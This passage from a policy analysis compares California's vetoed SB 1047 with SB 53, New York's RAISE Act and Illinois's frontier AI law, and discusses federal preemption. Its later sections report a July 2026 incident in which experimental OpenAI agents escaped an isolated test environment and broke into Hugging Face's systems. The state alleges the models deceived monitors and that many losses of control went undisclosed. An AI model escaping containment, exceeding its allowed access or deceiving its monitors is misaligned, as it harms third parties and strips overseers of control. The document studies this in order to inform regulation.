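- In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".
- In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement that federal rules already displaced conflicting state laws such as Colorado's AI Act.

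None of these was a statute. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argued that the president had no authority to eliminate state laws. But pressure can change state laws even without preemption. Colorado replaced its AI Act with a weaker law in May 2026, before any court had ruled on xAI's and the Justice Department's lawsuits against the original act.

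Trump's order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to powerful models for up to 30 days before wider release. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, called the order a "marked change" from his largely hands-off approach. According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, officials would decide which models counted by running classified tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. These tests are closer to what Newsom wanted than SB 1047's thresholds were, because they measure the danger itself. But the order disclaimed any mandatory licensing, and a voluntary scheme would not have triggered section 22609, so SB 1047 would have remained in force beside it. On 20 January 2025, Trump had revoked a similar but mandatory requirement from the Biden administration (PPC Land, *Trump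 signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, 2026).

A draft bill in Congress came closer to what Gao had in mind. Published in June 2026 by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, it would have required safety frameworks from developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It would also have blocked state laws on AI model development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, and that state attorneys general could still enforce the standards. Brad Carson, a former congressman who leads an advocacy group, objected that this would turn a minimum for state protections into a maximum.

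In July Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would stop states from adding new duties for developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 AI bills that had passed committee that summer had reached the House floor by mid-September. In November Trahan called for a version of the Act that would let more protective state laws stand. Congress had not enacted the Act by the end of that month.

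This fits Gao's forecast without confirming it. SB 1047 failed and no similar federal statute followed, but Trump's election would probably have slowed such a statute anyway. A stricter California law might also have provoked a harder push for preemption. The 2026 draft supports Gao's belief that state laws can prepare the way for federal ones, but it drew on laws that states passed after the veto, so losing SB 1047 did not end that process. Gao's doubts about federal action under Trump have held up for legislation, but less well for executive action.

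### The report that Newsom asked for

Newsom also objected that no "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI supported the bill. In September 2024 he asked three experts to help California develop guardrails: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had opposed SB 1047; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley. Their working group published its final report on 17 June 2025.

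Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, took no position on any particular bill. They argued that evidence can include more than harm that has already happened. For example, they wrote that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would cause extensive harm. They also advised policymakers to focus on "marginal risk", the danger a model adds beyond existing tools such as search engines. Gao had used much the same comparison to explain when a model contributes to a harm.

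They found that the evidence of danger had grown since the veto. In April 2025 OpenAI reported that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. In May Anthropic added stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. These were the companies' own assessments, and the laboratory trial of mid-2025 models later found no significant benefit for novices on its core tasks. Still, nine months of evidence had made Gao's wish for early rules look more reasonable.

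Bommasani and colleagues mostly sided with Newsom on thresholds. They wrote that training computing "should not be used alone", because algorithms improve quickly and because it doesn't measure how widely people use a model or the growing amount of computing that models use while answering questions. They thought it might work best as an easy first filter for developers who deserve a closer look. They also warned against thresholds based on a company's size, since small companies such as China's DeepSeek can build very influential models. They thought a state should be able to replace its chosen measure as well as update the number.

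They preferred thresholds based on a model's tested risks or its effects on society, but test results come only after training and social effects only after release. SB 1047 required security measures and a safety plan before training, when computing and cost were among the few things anyone could estimate. This supports the bill's use of them as thresholds. A law could use computing to decide who must write a plan, and test results to decide what safeguards the finished model needs.

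The working group based its case for transparency partly on an index of how much the major developers disclosed in 2024. The developers scored an average of 47% for information about risks, 31% for what they did to reduce those risks, and 15% for their models' effects after release. Bommasani and colleagues wanted more public information about safety practices, security and testing before release, and noted that SB 1047 had partly aimed to provide this.

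They also thought transparency was not enough, because developers do not fully understand their own models' risks. They called for assessments by outsiders with no commercial ties to the developer, and for legal protection for researchers who test models in good faith, since many companies' terms of service prohibited such testing. They recommended protecting whistleblowers and requiring developers to report harmful incidents. SB 1047 had included yearly audits, whistleblower protections and incident reports, but no equivalent protection for outside researchers.

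The report's eight main principles did not include a ban on releasing dangerous models or a requirement that companies be able to shut them down. The working group kept most of the bill's methods for finding out what companies were doing, but not its strongest means of stopping them. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, was meant to put the recommendations into law. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) called it "much narrower than its predecessor".

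## State laws after the veto and the 2026 incident that tested them

On 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 53, another AI safety bill by Wiener. The new law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. The law firm Goodwin called SB 1047 "a stricter version of the new law" in *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

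New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amendment to it in March 2026. Pozza, Scott and White noted in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that the amendment brought the act closer to California's law but kept a much shorter deadline for reporting incidents. Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), the act was the first state law to require independent safety audits of frontier models.

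All three laws use the same two thresholds. As enacted, SB 53 (reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, but most of its duties fall only on "large" developers, those with yearly revenue above $500 million. The final RAISE Act, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, has identical definitions, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the same figures for Illinois. The other Illinois entries in the table come from Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

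| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | Illinois law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Never | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Same as California | Same as California |
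| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes, for large developers | Yes, for large developers | Yes, for large developers |
| Duty of reasonable care | Yes | No | No | None in Morrison Foerster's summary |
| Ability to shut down | Yes | No | No | None in Morrison Foerster's summary |
| Outside audits | Yearly from 2026 | No | No | Yearly from 2028 |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours, or 24 | 72 hours, or 24 |
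| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and unpaid safety advisers | Employees whose job includes managing the risk of critical incidents | No provision | Employees who raise safety concerns |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of training compute cost, then 30%, if there is harm or an imminent threat | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

### What SB 53 kept

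SB 53 made safety plans compulsory, which was the main thing Gao wanted from SB 1047. A large developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". The framework has to describe how the company decides which capabilities are dangerous, what safeguards it applies, how it protects model weights and how it manages the risks of using its models internally. The Attorney General can sue a company that doesn't follow its framework or misleads the public about it.

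A company must therefore now keep a plan, but it can still weaken that plan and only has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. In February 2026, when SB 53 was already in force, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause. The law did not require any company to make such a promise. SB 1047 would at least have required developers to describe the conditions for a full shutdown, which came closest to the hard commitments that Gao found missing. SB 53 has no similar requirement among the ten topics that a framework must cover.

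There is a reasonable case for starting with compulsory transparency. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three state laws, argued that it suits a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Gao saw SB 1047 as a first step, so he might have accepted a smaller one.

SB 53 improved on SB 1047 in some ways. It has no cost threshold, so a model stays covered when training gets cheaper. Its penalties also apply to missing documents and false statements even if nobody has been hurt, unlike SB 1047's percentage penalties. But the penalties are small. For a model that cost $1 billion to train, SB 1047 would have allowed a first penalty of up to $100 million, a hundred times SB 53's cap.

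The revenue threshold also leaves a gap, because a company with a very powerful model and $400 million in revenue needs no safety framework. It must still report serious incidents and publish basic facts about each model, such as its intended uses, but SB 53's penalty clause would not cover it because the clause applies only to large developers. Newsom's working group had warned against relying on company size.

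Whistleblower protection also survived, but for fewer people. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualified. The new protections cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety researcher like Gao might qualify, but an engineer who maintains the computing clusters and notices something alarming probably would not. California's general whistleblower law still protects that engineer for reporting a breach of the law, but not necessarily for reporting a danger that breaks no law. SB 1047 would have protected the engineer in both cases.

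Employees who qualify get strong protection. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. The narrow definition is still a loss, because employees are often the only people who can tell whether a company is following its published plan.

### What SB 53 dropped

The largest omission is the duty of reasonable care. SB 53 mentions "due care" only in its opening findings, where the legislature says that safety will partly depend on it. A company with a poor plan could have broken the law under SB 1047, but it complies with SB 53 if it publishes that plan and follows it. SB 53 also drops the ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

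Gao thought SB 1047's reasonable care standard was too weak to prevent the worst outcomes, so he might not have expected much from keeping it. But it was the part of the bill that let a court judge whether a safety plan was adequate. SB 53 leaves other legal duties in place, so ordinary negligence law still applies, but it mostly helps people who have already been harmed.

The enacted law, SB 53, also leaves out outside audits and the requirement to be able to shut a model down. A July 2025 version of the bill had included yearly audits from 2030, a date chosen to give the auditing industry time to grow, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Under the enacted law, companies only have to describe how they use outside evaluators and disclose how much those evaluators helped assess each new model. In *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to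 Finish Line*, Winshell (2025) attributed the weakening of the bill to lobbying by the technology industry.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of experimental models in an environment it had meant to isolate from the internet. The models got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

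California later alleged that about 700 AI agents (programs that use a model to carry out tasks with little human direction) took part over roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to get the answers to the test. They accessed five customer datasets, but Hugging Face found no effect on other customer-facing models, datasets or applications, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

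SB 53 had been in force for half a year, and this was the sort of event that people might expect an AI safety law to cover. The state said that it fell below the law's reporting threshold, as Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported. The enacted text makes the reason fairly clear. A developer must report a "critical safety incident", which means one of the following:

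- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or injury;
- harm from a "catastrophic risk", which requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of property damage, from a single incident;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk.

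The hack caused no known deaths or injuries, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so the first three headings do not apply. The third is the most surprising, because a company can lose control of hundreds of agents that then attack another business and have nothing to report under it unless somebody is physically hurt.

The fourth category comes closer. It excludes behaviour during a test designed to elicit deception, but OpenAI was testing hacking skills, so the exclusion probably would not apply. It would be harder to show that the models deceived OpenAI, rather than just breaking out, and that this demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe. In its later lawsuit, the state alleged that OpenAI's models tried to deceive monitors about their misbehaviour, so its earlier conclusion was at least open to argument.

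New York's 72-hour deadline would not have helped, because the RAISE Act defines a critical safety incident in the same way and so would not have required a report either.

Wiener said that choosing the narrower law had been a mistake and that Newsom should have gone with the original bill.

### Would SB 1047 have required a report?

SB 1047 would have required developers to report any "artificial intelligence safety incident" affecting a covered model to the Attorney General within 72 hours. The bill's definition of such an incident has several parts, and the July incident meets some of them more easily than others.

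The duty to report would have applied only to models the bill covered. OpenAI's experimental models in mid-2026 very probably passed the bill's computing and cost thresholds, although a small one might not have. The models were unreleased, but the duty did not depend on release.

The incident also had to involve at least one of four kinds of event. Two do not fit, because nobody used the models to cause a critical harm, and an agent escaping from a test environment is different from a model's weights escaping. The third, "critical failure of technical or administrative controls", fits well, because OpenAI acknowledged in a report on 26 August that its models had bypassed the controls meant to isolate them. The fourth, a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", probably fits too. OpenAI's lawyers could have said that the agents were completing a hacking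 test as the company had asked, but nobody asked them to break into another company.

The last requirement is the most debatable. The incident had to "demonstrably" increase the risk of a critical harm, such as $500 million of damage from a model acting on its own, but the harm did not have to happen. Hundreds of agents with strong hacking skills were loose on the internet for more than two days, which clearly made serious damage more likely than if they had stayed inside the test environment.

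The better reading of SB 1047 is that it would have required a report of the incident, though a court might have disagreed. OpenAI could have argued that the agents were only trying to get test answers and did little damage, or that the incident revealed an existing danger without adding to it. The second argument would excuse almost any failure of controls that ended without disaster, which is when an early report is most useful.

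The 72 hours would have started when OpenAI learned of the incident, or learned enough to reasonably believe it had happened. According to the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI claims it found out only when Hugging Face told it, days later. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI had ignored or missed warning signs for weeks. If OpenAI did understand those signs, the 72 hours would have started sooner.

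A report on this incident might have added little, since OpenAI announced it anyway. SB 1047 would have made a bigger difference for incidents that the public did not hear about. OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, according to the complaint, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. Each undisclosed incident would have had to meet the bill's definition to require a report, and many may have been too minor. But the Attorney General would have received reports of the serious ones as they happened, without needing a subpoena.

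It is much less clear that SB 1047 would have prevented the break-in. Its ban on dangerous uses did not apply to training or "reasonable evaluation", and the models were being evaluated at the time. The duties that applied before training, such as taking reasonable care and being able to shut models down, would still have been in force. But a company cannot shut down agents it does not know have escaped, and OpenAI says it learned of the escape from Hugging Face. Better monitoring would therefore have mattered more than the ability to shut models down.

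### Calls for stricter rules, and a lawsuit

In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed. *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) reported that it wanted the framework to "be amended to expand safeguards". The request met with suspicion about OpenAI's motives because of its timing. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) pointed out that the request came after OpenAI's own models had escaped from testing. A company in that position has an obvious interest in appearing responsible and in helping to write the rules it expects to face.

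However, OpenAI's position had started to change before the hack became public, so embarrassment over Hugging Face cannot be the whole explanation. According to the Daily Herald, both OpenAI and Anthropic had supported the Illinois bill, which included yearly audits, while it was going through the legislature.

On 18 September Newsom issued an order asking experts to consider independent audits and a shutoff for AI models. SB 1047 had contained both when he vetoed it. He was now willing to consider these measures, but the order did not require companies to adopt either.

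SB 53 also requires a review, but this may miss the problem. By 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The required review does not include the definition of a critical safety incident, which let the hack go unreported.

Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation in September and sued OpenAI on 16 November in San Francisco Superior Court. The lawsuit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. Both are general laws that are decades older than modern AI. Bonta argues that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards. He also argues that the company knew its models were dangerous and endangered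 the public by testing them in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

In its complaint, the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. It also describes attacks on other targets, including foreign government databases of health information. The state says OpenAI answered subpoenas with public material and redacted copies of a few dozen communications. The state still has to prove these allegations.

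OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit appeared to single OpenAI out for a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He told Boone that since the incident the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions or goals. He added that it would keep working with the Attorney General's office. He did not address whether OpenAI's earlier promises about safety were true, and much of the case depends on that question.

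The state wants court orders that would change how OpenAI works, restitution, and any profits from the alleged violations. It also wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its main company. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total only $400,000. The total could be far larger if the court counted the customers OpenAI allegedly misled. Either way, the court orders and the loss of profits are probably a greater threat to OpenAI than the penalties.

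The lawsuit lends some support to the view that existing law could deal with dangerous AI. But SB 1047's audits and the Attorney General's right under the bill to see full safety protocols would have routinely provided some of the information that Bonta is now seeking through subpoenas and a lawsuit. SB 53 only requires companies to keep, for five years, unredacted versions of what they publish.

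### Gao's forecast of momentum

Gao guessed that passing SB 1047 would create momentum for further regulation. The later laws suggest that one state's law makes the next more likely. Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) explained that New York then replaced much of the RAISE Act with California's text. Illinois built on both states' laws. Dougherty (2026) reported that lawmakers estimated the three states account for roughly 40% of the American AI market.

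A milder law that passes can also lead other states to weaken stricter ones, as California's did in New York. New York's original RAISE Act used SB 1047's thresholds for computing and cost. Its maximum penalties were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, the same as SB 1047's for a model that cost $100 million. The amendment cut them to $1 million and $3 million. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* described this as bringing them closer to California's. Illinois went the other way and added audits.

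If Newsom had signed SB 1047, other states might have copied its duty of care too. But the technology industry might have fought harder against the next bill, or legislators elsewhere might have waited to see how California's law worked. The veto itself led to a working group, and Senator Scott Wiener used the group's recommendations to expand SB 53, according to his *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. The hack did more than any earlier law to prompt the calls for stricter rules after July 2026.

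States passed AI laws after SB 1047 was vetoed, so it is impossible to tell from the record whether they would have passed more or stronger ones had it become law. The delay is easier to measure, since SB 1047 would have required yearly audits from January 2026, six months before the Hugging Face incident, and Illinois will require them two years later, from January 2028.
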